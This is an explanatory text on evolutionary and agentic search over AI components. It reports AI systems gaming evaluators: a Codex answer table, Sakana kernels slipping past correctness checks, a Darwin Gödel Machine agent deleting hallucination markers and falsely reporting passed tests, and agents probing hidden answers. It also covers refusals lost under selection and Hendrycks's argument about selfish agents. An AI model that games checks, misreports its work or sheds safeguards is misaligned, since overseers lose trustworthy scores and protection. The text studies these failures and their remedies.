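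GenProg repairs programs by evolving patches, and it scores each patch by how many tests the patched program passes. In one trial, it was used to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and the winning patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, which caused the evaluator to give perfect scores to it and to other candidates. The researchers saw many perfect scores appear at once, read the programs and found that they still didn't work.

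In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. The score depended on a simulator's estimate of the forces. Some candidates braked so hard that the estimate became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt had expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. When he could find no bug in the search itself, he suspected the simulator.

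In one experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment, but programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage during normal running and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

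The programs that happened to behave differently under test conditions left more descendants, even though nothing in them represented a test or a wish to pass it.

### When a language model writes the changes

Random mutation can find a flaw in a check only by chance, whereas a language model can read the task, guess how someone would check it and write a complete workaround in a single edit. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work by typing commands. Frontier models given only the task description could exploit the tests in 323 of the tasks, or 16 percent.

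*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building 30 substantial programs, including a database and an operating system kernel. The agent can run a set of visible tests, which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, without adding requirements. In an extreme case, the task was to build a C compiler, and OpenAI's Codex produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible test programs. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

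Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program around Codex discarded that compiler and kept the table because the table had the higher visible score. Random edits would hardly ever produce such a table, so the model clearly made a difference too.

Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. A more typical case was a database whose commands worked individually but failed when a query combined them. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking because they measure reward hacking as the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates. A large difference is therefore evidence that the visible score is misleading, but not that the model planned to cheat. Stronger models had smaller differences, although no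 model eliminated the difference, and longer searches did not reliably reduce it.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of this kind in an evolutionary search over AI components involved the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for evolving GPU kernels that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. Language models first translate an operation from PyTorch, a library for neural networks, into CUDA, the system for programming Nvidia's chips. In each later round, the models receive up to five correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and generate four new ones. The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's and measures how long the kernel takes to run.

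In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a modest median speed-up of 1.34 times over PyTorch across 250 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark of such operations. The publicity focused on the largest speed-ups. Sakana advertised 10 to 100 times for common operations, and Lange and colleagues reported 381 times for one of them on the project's website.

Outsiders tested the kernels within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, and Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed to an error in Sakana's code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits an outside user with finding the main flaw. A weakness in how the evaluation code handled memory let some kernels avoid the correctness check, so they could get a good time without computing properly.

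By 24 February, Sakana had confirmed the flaw, apologised and tightened its tests. It also said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025). Before the announcement, Sakana had caught one exploit, in which kernels reused results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown those results out, but this had not led the team to the next flaw. The chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

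The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared that September and lists 88 of 200 KernelBench tasks as flawed. In most, the PyTorch code that the kernel had to beat was wasteful, so even a correct kernel could get a large speed-up that meant little. In another, the right answer didn't depend on the main input, and a kernel that hard-coded the constant part of the answer ran 124 times as fast. Leaving out the flawed tasks cut the revised system's average speed-up from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

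Those two averages show that bad tasks can account for most of an average gain, but they don't directly correct the February figures, because both the models and the tests had changed. The new tests vary the inputs and starting values and time each kernel in several ways. Some kernels evolved for one input size still lost performance on others.

### A perfect score from removing the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar failure on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside its coding agents, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running anything, especially when its prompt had become very long. In one example it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search to see whether the agents could evolve a way to stop these hallucinations.

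To detect hallucinated tool calls, the team had the agent's code write markers into its log whenever it actually used a tool. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to imitate the markers too, so markers in the model's own text were a sign of a hallucination. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without hallucinations. Only then could it earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The team hid the checking functions from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

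The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use, and later versions tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text when no tool had run. This stops the agent from relying on invented results, though the model can still invent them, and Zhang and colleagues accept it as an honest partial solution.

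Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, it removed the markers the evaluator used to detect hallucinations, which remained but were no longer detected.

The edit looks harmless. A comment in the code describes it as using a structured format instead of text markers, a change a programmer might make without thinking about the evaluator. The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the check. The search ranked agent 114 above agent 96, and would have done so either way.

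Zhang and colleagues found that such cases were more common when the agents could see the checking functions, although they give no rates. Hiding the functions was not enough to prevent these cases because the evaluator relied on evidence that the candidate's own code produced.

### How often a better score is misleading

Single cases are weak evidence of how often candidates score well without doing the task. Zhao and colleagues measured the frequency in an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, for a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They ran a tree search that repeatedly edits code and selects candidates by a public score, and they kept a private score that the search never used.

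The study used 43 kernel tasks and 10 algorithm tasks, such as scheduling and packing. For kernels, the public score was the speed-up in an isolated test, and the private score was the speed of a full training run with the kernel installed. For algorithms, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used all of them. Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, each worked on every task for 100 steps, with three trials. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

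By that definition, 73.8 percent of the kernel results and 46.8 percent of the algorithm results were reward hacking. In runs without countermeasures, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of reward hacking on kernels, at 84.0 percent, and the lowest on algorithms, at 33.3 percent. GPT-5.1 Codex had the lowest rate on kernels and the highest on algorithms.

The problem also grew with the length of the search. On the kernel tasks, the share with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. According to the study, this is because the early steps find most of the genuine improvements, and later ones increasingly raise only the public score.

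The definition probably makes the reward hacking rates for kernels too high. If an operation takes 1 percent of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by half a percent, and ordinary timing error could hide a gain that small. A legitimate kernel would then count as reward hacking.

The study also tested a countermeasure called retrospection, in which the model reviews the history of its search for signs that it is exploiting the benchmark. Any warning goes into later prompts. The table gives the reward-hacking rates, averaged over the three models.

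| When the model reviewed its search | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The drop on kernels from reviewing 15 percent of steps may be partly chance, since reviewing 10 or 20 percent had no effect. Reviewing every new best score had the largest benefit on kernels and did the most harm on algorithms. The reviews don't change the public score, so selection still favours any exploit they miss.

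### Hidden tests

A test hidden from the candidate immediately exposed the stored-answer compiler. Selecting on private scores may also be why Srikanth and colleagues measured a falling reward-hacking rate along AIDE²'s lineage. But a hidden test only helps if it doesn't share the visible test's weaknesses.

Anthropic's experiment with automated research is a good example. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work for a total of 800 hours on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Like an evolutionary search, the experiment aimed to raise an automatic score, but it was not one because the agents decided for themselves what to try next. A method's score was the fraction it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a fully supervised strong model. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven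 days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97.

The agents also found several shortcuts. On mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so they could do without the weaker model's supervision. Methods that relied on such patterns also scored well on the held-out tests, because the different or harder questions in those tests had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing discoveries on entirely new datasets. When they did this with two methods found on chat data, the better one also worked on mathematics and coding, while the other worked on mathematics but not coding.

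Another option is to show the agent better tests. In SpecBench, adding visible tests of combined features cut the difference between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but on the C compiler task the difference grew by 25 points. Richer tests seem to help when the model can already do the work but the original tests don't require it.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

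In the GenProg, Sakana and Darwin Gödel Machine cases, the candidate could affect the evaluator or the evidence it used. The remedy is to run the evaluator separately, with its own copy of the answers and its own record of what the candidate did. Wen and colleagues did much of this by removing the answers from the agents' working environment and scoring the agents' predictions on a remote server.

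This prevents tampering, but the scores still carry information. Some agents worked out a few of the hidden answers by comparing the scores of slightly different submissions. Others trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored highest by luck. None of the researchers had predicted the hacks they saw, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

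A narrow interface limits what a candidate can do. In FunSearch and Google's job scheduler, fixed code around the evolved function meant that a bad candidate could give a poor result but not an invalid one. However, a narrow interface also prevents the search from finding improvements outside it. This defence is hardest to use for agents that rewrite their own code, which pose the greatest risk and have a very wide interface by design.

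The scoring formula needs similar care. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns about rules that the evaluator enforces only through a penalty. If breaking a rule adds 30 points and the penalty is 10, the search will favour candidates that break it. Google recommends making the penalty much larger and, if that fails, stating explicitly that such solutions are invalid.

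The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, which remove evaluation noise but repeat the same test inputs. Ofria's programs exploited this kind of repetition. Fixed seeds therefore make it more important to check the winners on held-out data, as the guide also advises.

### Limits on submissions

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how many scores agents get, so that they learn less about the test, suppressed the hacks only at a very strict limit of around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared.

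Such a limit is even less practical in evolutionary search, because selection needs a score for every candidate. In the eight-switch example, ten evaluations covered only two generations. A strict limit is realistic only for a separate final test, where the team checks a few finished candidates and does not feed the results back into the search.

### Human audit

People can't read every candidate, but they can look where something seems wrong. Feldt became suspicious because a hard problem turned out to be easy, and agent 114's perfect score after two modifications was a similar warning. Looking for suspicious results works less well when an exploit gives a believable score. If Sakana's faulty kernels had been 20 percent faster instead of many times faster, outsiders would have had less reason to check them.

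Publishing the candidates also helps. Because Sakana released its kernels, others could find the flaw quickly. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later used the same archive as a baseline, but screened it first. For each of 59 problems, it checked the supposedly correct kernels from fastest to slowest, rejecting any that gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, until one passed or none were left.

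Language models can do some of this reading. According to Zhao and colleagues, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that model judges were better than held-out tests at detecting reward hacking by coding agents. Auditors can also examine the evaluator before a search begins. Zhong and colleagues propose a loop that alternates between attacking a test and repairing it, so people don't have to patch each task by hand.

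Even work that humans supervise closely needs a good test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous human guidance, and the compiler passes a standard suite of more than 900 programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs. The standard suite had tested only valid ones.

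The difference of 14.5 points is much smaller than the median of 55 for autonomous agents on the same task, but the comparison is biased in favour of the supervised compiler because about half of the hidden tests came from the suite that guided its development. If it passed all of those, it passed only about two thirds of the rest.

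## What happens to properties that the score does not measure?

The C compiler that Claude wrote under human guidance did the job that people tested, but it also accepted invalid programs. This wasn't cheating, because people hadn't tested whether it rejected them.

An evolutionary search can also remove a property that the initial designs had but the score does not measure. Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files. A variant that skips the question finishes sooner and solves the same tasks, so it scores slightly higher and leaves more descendants. The agent can become less safe even while the score measures task performance accurately, unlike when a candidate exploits its evaluator and makes the score inaccurate.

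### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and children. Give each candidate a number z for the property, such as 1 if it has a safety check and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the number of children it leaves, and Δz the average difference between its children and itself. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

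Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term is the change due to selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative when candidates with the property tend to leave fewer children. The second term is the change due to mutation and crossover, where E is the average over all parents. This term is negative when children tend to lose the property their parents had.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that the equation does not refer to genetics, so it applies equally to programs and prompts. Selection changes a property's average whenever the property correlates with the score, even if the fitness function does not include that property.

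### A check that costs two points

Suppose candidates with a safety check score 0.48, candidates without it score 0.50, and 90 percent of the population has the check at the start. Under fitness-proportional selection, the number of children is proportional to the score, so the score can stand in for w. The average score is 0.482 and the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.48 − 0.50) = −0.0018. Dividing the covariance by the average score gives a change of −0.0037, so the share with the check falls from 90 to about 89.6 percent in one generation.

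Few people would notice that, but the ratio of candidates with the check to candidates without it starts at 9 to 1 and is multiplied by 0.48/0.50 = 0.96 every generation. The table shows the share of candidates that still have the check, along with two variations.

| Generation | Fitness-proportional selection | Same, but 1% of copies lose the check by mutation | Tournaments of two, no evaluation noise |
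|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 88% | 83% | 3% |
| 50 | 54% | 21% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 2% | 0% |

In the second variation, a candidate with the check wins a tournament only if its opponent has the check too, so the share of candidates with the check is squared every generation. Evaluation noise slows the decline. With the 4.5 points of noise that Zeng and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench, the share would drop below half after ten generations instead of three.

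Mutation can also restore checks, since the language model making the changes may have learned good programming habits. If it restored the check in 2 percent of the copies that lacked it and never removed one, the share of candidates with the check would settle at 50 percent under fitness-proportional selection. At a restoration rate of 4 percent or more, the check would spread to every candidate.

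In a small population, luck matters more than a two-point difference in score. If 18 of 20 candidates have the check and there is no mutation, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the check an 81 percent chance of spreading to all of them; otherwise it disappears. With 1,000 candidates, it would almost certainly disappear. A small population can also lose a property that does not lower the score, as the eight-switch search lost its worked examples when candidate C dropped out.

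### Accuracy in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether selection could change an unrewarded property when nobody gave the agents an objective. Each run had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, they answered arithmetic questions that involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

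Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for each token they wrote and had no penalty for mistakes. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent took its place, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told the payment rule, and the agents got no feedback. A third condition had no payments and replaced two random agents each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

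| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Founding prompts with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

In the market that charged for tokens, a wrong answer earned as much as a right one, and accuracy collapsed. The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers reliably, but the surviving prompts discouraged this, including one that began "You are a silent calculator". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

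The random condition measures the second term of the Price equation by itself, which here is the effect of rewriting the prompts. Without selection, accuracy seemed to drift upwards, though ten runs were too few to confirm this. Selection, rather than rewriting, therefore explains the fall to 10 percent. About 13 of the 20 founding prompts left no descendants in the random condition, which shows how much a small population loses by chance.

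This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and chose a task where they already expected accuracy to depend on token use. Also, an arithmetic service that gets nine in ten answers wrong is failing at its main job, and a customer who checked the answers would soon notice. The loss of a property that matters only occasionally could be much harder to notice.

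### Refusals that disappeared

Ordinary coding benchmarks contain no harmful requests, so their scores do not measure whether an agent refuses them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured agents' refusals before and after the agents had improved themselves on such benchmarks.

In one experiment, a tree search called AFlow ran for 20 rounds to improve a workflow, the sequence of model calls that an agent makes. The search started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and selected workflows by their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. On a separate set of requests for harmful code, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

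The winning workflow looked harmless: it generated three solutions independently, then had the model combine them or choose the best. Shao and colleagues found that the model favored more detailed solutions in this last step. For example, it chose a working piece of malware over a version that only printed messages. A rough calculation supports their explanation. If the three attempts refused independently and the last step always selected an answer over a refusal, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8 percent. Refusals of the same request are probably not independent, but this figure is close to the rate they measured.

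Another agent, built on the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept a memory of strategies that had worked on SWE-bench. After three rounds, its refusal rate had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. This experiment had no competing candidates, so it shows that inherited experience can change an unscored property without selection.

The researchers' remedies helped only a little. Telling the second agent that its memories were only for reference raised refusals to 66.9 percent, and adding a safety instruction to the workflow's last step raised refusals from 5.6 to 13.1 percent.

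The workflow result comes from one search with one model, and the starting agent already complied with most of the harmful requests. The paper doesn't report how other workflows in the search behaved, so it can't show whether selection favoured less cautious workflows or whether most multi-step workflows would have refused fewer requests anyway.

Properties that the score does not measure can also be lost suddenly. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent with a memory behaved steadily until about round 60. Then, after receiving a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A safety test at round 50 would not have predicted this.

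### Does selection remove safeguards in general?

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution will remove safety protections unless the fitness function rewards safety. Tools that validate inputs, filter outputs or check permissions take time and sometimes block useful actions, so selection will favor faster tools without these protections. After many generations, the protections will be gone.

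The survey infers that properties the score does not measure can be lost over generations, but it does not measure this loss. It cites Shao and colleagues, who measured refusals and insecure tools but did not track whether safety tools disappeared over generations. The survey also warns that a 1 percent loss per generation would compound to about 40 percent after 50 generations, a figure calculated from an assumed rate rather than observed.

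The argument is sound for safeguards that lower the score, but an unscored property can also improve. For example, reward hacking became rarer along AIDE²'s lineage without direct selection against it. By the Price equation, the direction of change depends on whether the property correlates positively or negatively with the score, which people have to measure for each property.

Lo and Zhao's formal result on wrong targets applies here too, since an evaluator that omits something people care about has the wrong target. Unlike most searches, their model has a correction, in which individuals that behave correctly in the real environment leave more descendants regardless of the evaluator's score and eventually take over.

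Selection can take many generations to make correct behaviour common. Suppose the best policy is to choose one of two actions 60 percent of the time, but the evaluator's target is 50 percent, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves correctly. By the model's formula, the correct group's advantage is about 2 percent per generation, so it would need roughly 450 generations to make up half the population. This estimate comes from a theorem about an idealised population, not an experiment. The theorem also assumes that some correct individuals remain and that real failures reduce the number of descendants. In a search over AI components, the real failures usually come later, when people are already using the selected component.

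### Hendrycks's wider argument

Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to the whole AI industry. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between one version and the next, and differences in how widely versions spread. He argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, because companies will use many different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy those that succeed.

He expects the most successful agents to be "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will tend to do better. Deceiving people and gaining influence could also help an agent spread. If companies that hand more decisions to such agents beat their competitors, people may gradually lose control without anyone choosing that.

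The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet the three minimal conditions without being much like evolution in the wild. People direct AI development with some foresight, copy ideas freely between lineages and sometimes replace whole designs at once. They compare it to domestication, in which breeders have often selected animals for docility, and they see no reason why even ruthless market competition must favour aggression. They do agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AIs went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. In a later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry even calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things.

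Hendrycks anticipated the appeal to artificial selection. He argues that companies under pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, and that a careful developer can't stop others from building more selfish agents. He also argues that by the time people discover a bad trait in an agent, they may depend on the agent too heavily to remove it.

The disagreement depends largely on what the people selecting can see. A breeder who wants docile animals can see which ones bite, but an evolutionary search selects on a score, so the two-point safety check disappears even though the people who designed the process would have preferred to keep it. Domestication is therefore a good reply to the claim that selection will make AIs seek dominance, but a weaker reply to the claim that safeguards will erode. Eroding safeguards are also far from Hendrycks's conclusion. The market agents became careless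 and the workflow became more compliant, but neither experiment found agents that sought power.

### Making selection take the property into account

The simplest remedy is to score the property. In the safety-check example, a bonus of 0.03 would raise the score of candidates with the check to 0.51, and their share would grow from 90 to 96 percent in 50 generations. But a candidate that lost the check and gained 0.10 on the task would still outscore them. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a general version of this for an agent that chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the agent gives each a fixed weight, and the task's weight is positive, it will break the rule almost every time when the task is valuable enough. Scoring a property also makes it a target of the search, so candidates may evolve a check that runs but does nothing.

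Pareto selection uses no weights and removes a candidate only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. GEPA chooses parents by a similar rule, with separate tasks in place of measures. Suppose candidate K scores 0.50 and blocks 20 percent of harmful requests, L scores 0.48 and blocks 95 percent, and M scores 0.47 and blocks 90 percent. Pareto selection removes M, because L beats it on both measures, and keeps K and L. The safer design L stays available, but someone still has to choose between it and K at the end. Pareto selection also becomes less useful as measures are added, because it removes fewer candidates. Of 100 random candidates, about 5 survive with two unrelated measures and about 94 survive with ten.

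A pass/fail gate rejects every candidate that fails a required test, however high its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine used one to protect an ability it needed, admitting a child to the archive only if it could still edit code. But Brennan and colleagues warn that a mistaken prohibition can be harmful, because experience can't correct it. The test also has to be very reliable. If it wrongly passes 1 percent of unsafe candidates and the search proposes 5,000 unsafe candidates, about 50 will get through, and selection will favour any that score higher without the safeguard.

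These protections have to stay in place. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an agent that has learned a rule from human rewards gradually loses it if later training rewards only the task. The loss takes longer in proportion to the agent's experience with the rule. None of the three remedies protects a property that nobody has thought of. Shao and colleagues found the missing refusals because they ran a safety benchmark that the search had not used.

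### Evolving rules for a group of agents

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) included social outcomes in the score from the start. Each candidate was a constitution, a short, prioritized list of rules for six language-model agents. The agents worked in two teams, gathering materials for building projects on a six-by-six grid over 40 turns. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated the agent that had contributed least, which gave agents a reason to sabotage each other.

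The fitness function was

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with a minimum of zero. The search ran for 30 rounds with three separate populations, starting from rules that told agents to attack opponents and hoard resources. The table compares the winner with three other constitutions, each tested ten times.

| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
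| Starting rules (attack and hoard) | 0.000 | 26% | 100% |
| Written by people: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% |

Selection can produce peaceful behaviour when conflict lowers the score, even from a hostile start. But the evolved rules did not make agents safer than the human-written ones. There was no conflict under either set, and survival was the same because the simulation always eliminated four of the six agents. The evolved rules' whole advantage came from productivity. Their top rule was to deposit materials immediately, while agents told to be helpful and honest spent 62 percent of their actions on social activity, mostly messages.

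The comparison also favours evolution because the evolved constitution was revised using results from repeated trials, while the others were never revised. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes only the game, not the scoring formula, and tells Claude that there is no explicit winner.

The score's weights allow the kind of loophole that Brennan and colleagues describe. Rules that raised productivity by 45 percentage points through theft would add 0.225 to the score and lose at most 0.2 for conflict, so they could have won, although none did in this search.

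Neither the starting constitution nor the evolved one has a rule about honesty. The score did not measure honesty, so selection did not favor adding such a rule. The agents sent very few messages under the evolved rules, and the paper doesn't measure whether those messages were more or less truthful than before.

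## Can people understand what the search produces?

Most fitness functions don't measure how easy a design is to understand, so an evolutionary search can lose this property too. Some evolved components are short formulas that an engineer can read in a minute, while others have parts that experts have studied closely but not explained.

### Three questions

Transparency covers three questions:

- What does the component do, including on inputs that nobody has tested?
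- How does it work, or in other words, how do its parts produce that behaviour?
- Why did it win over the alternatives?

Suppose an engineer adds a re-ranking step to the document pipeline by hand, and an evolutionary search switches on the same code. Anyone can answer the first two questions equally well in both cases because the code is the same, but the third answer differs. The engineer added the step to bring buried passages to the top. The search kept it because candidates that had it scored well, which may have happened for the same reason, for another reason, or by luck.

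Evolution therefore doesn't make a component harder to read if people wrote all its pieces. The second question becomes much harder to answer when the search space includes designs that no person would build.

### A circuit without a clock

The classic example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex and presented in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search that tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to describe.

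The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

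The search started with 50 random bit strings. The evaluator loaded each candidate onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between them. Earlier attempts had failed because the evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements didn't raise a candidate's score. The output of the best of the 50 random candidates didn't depend on its input. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

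Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. Tracing the wires back from the output ruled out about half the cells. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at a constant value, and left them fixed if the score didn't drop. This left only 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing the output of one such cell badly hurt the circuit's performance, even though that output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

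The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to the particular hardware it ran on. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered on one of the tones. Moving the best design to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7 percent, although 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

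Thompson explains why circuits designed by people seldom behave like this. Nobody can work out how every piece of metal and silicon in a chip affects every other piece, so engineers divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts interact, and build larger units from them. In digital design, for example, each cell has to settle at 0 or 1 before the next one uses its output. These limits also make the finished circuit understandable. The search needed only a score, so it could use the cells as analogue amplifiers.

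### What later analysis explained

Researchers later worked out how most of the circuit works. They drew it as a logic diagram with three parts and found that it determines its output in the 200 nanoseconds after the input drops from high to low. In that time, the first part oscillates in a way that depends on how long the input was high, and the other two parts turn that oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the wires that carry these signals and slightly change their delays.

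The researchers could not explain how the length of the pulse affects the oscillation. The input stays high for 50 or 500 microseconds, and measurements of power use and internal signals found no activity for nearly all of that time. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. They examined the first ancestor that responded to the tones, but its logic diagram was identical to its parent's. Their best guess was that some unintended part of the chip slowly stores or loses charge during the pulse.

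The partial explanation was still useful because it showed that every high pulse resets the circuit to the same logical state, so the circuit is very unlikely to drift into a fault after running for a long time. The evaluator's five-second tests could not have established this reliability.

Thompson's circuit is an extreme case, although Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter have since evolved two other analogue circuits on FPGAs without clocks. Most AI components are software, which can't exploit the physics of a chip in this way. But a prompt runs on a language model, whose inner workings people understand much less well than digital logic. A search can exploit the model's quirks as Thompson's search exploited those of the chip.

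### Prompts that read as nonsense

PromptQuine is an evolutionary search that starts with a prompt made of worked examples and improves it by deleting one to four tokens per mutation. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) tested it on six classification tasks with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Deleting about half of the prompt raised average accuracy from 69.6 to 77.5 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for Promptbreeder's instructions. When the starting prompt had four times as many examples, PromptQuine reached 81.3 percent and Promptbreeder 75.2.

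The results are hard to read. In a pilot study that used a simpler search, the winning prompt for arithmetic problems was "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". It scored 86.7 percent, while the grammatical original, which was five words longer, scored 81.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues could explain only part of the effect. Existing methods for estimating each token's importance didn't reliably predict which tokens to delete. Many of the pruned prompts kept the words used as answers, such as "great" for a positive review, and removing these words lowered accuracy slightly on average. But with random answer words, ordinary prompts did no better than chance, while some pruned prompts did almost as well as with sensible ones, and nobody knows why. Final accuracy on one task also ranged from 60.8 to 75.1 percent depending on minor changes to the original prompt's layout, so it is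 hard to predict how a small edit will affect such a prompt.

PromptQuine can only delete tokens from a prompt, so its prompts almost inevitably become ungrammatical. The experiment therefore shows that unreadable prompts can outscore readable ones, but not that searches generally produce them. Promptbreeder, EvoPrompt and GEPA use a language model to write the changes, and their prompts mostly remain readable.

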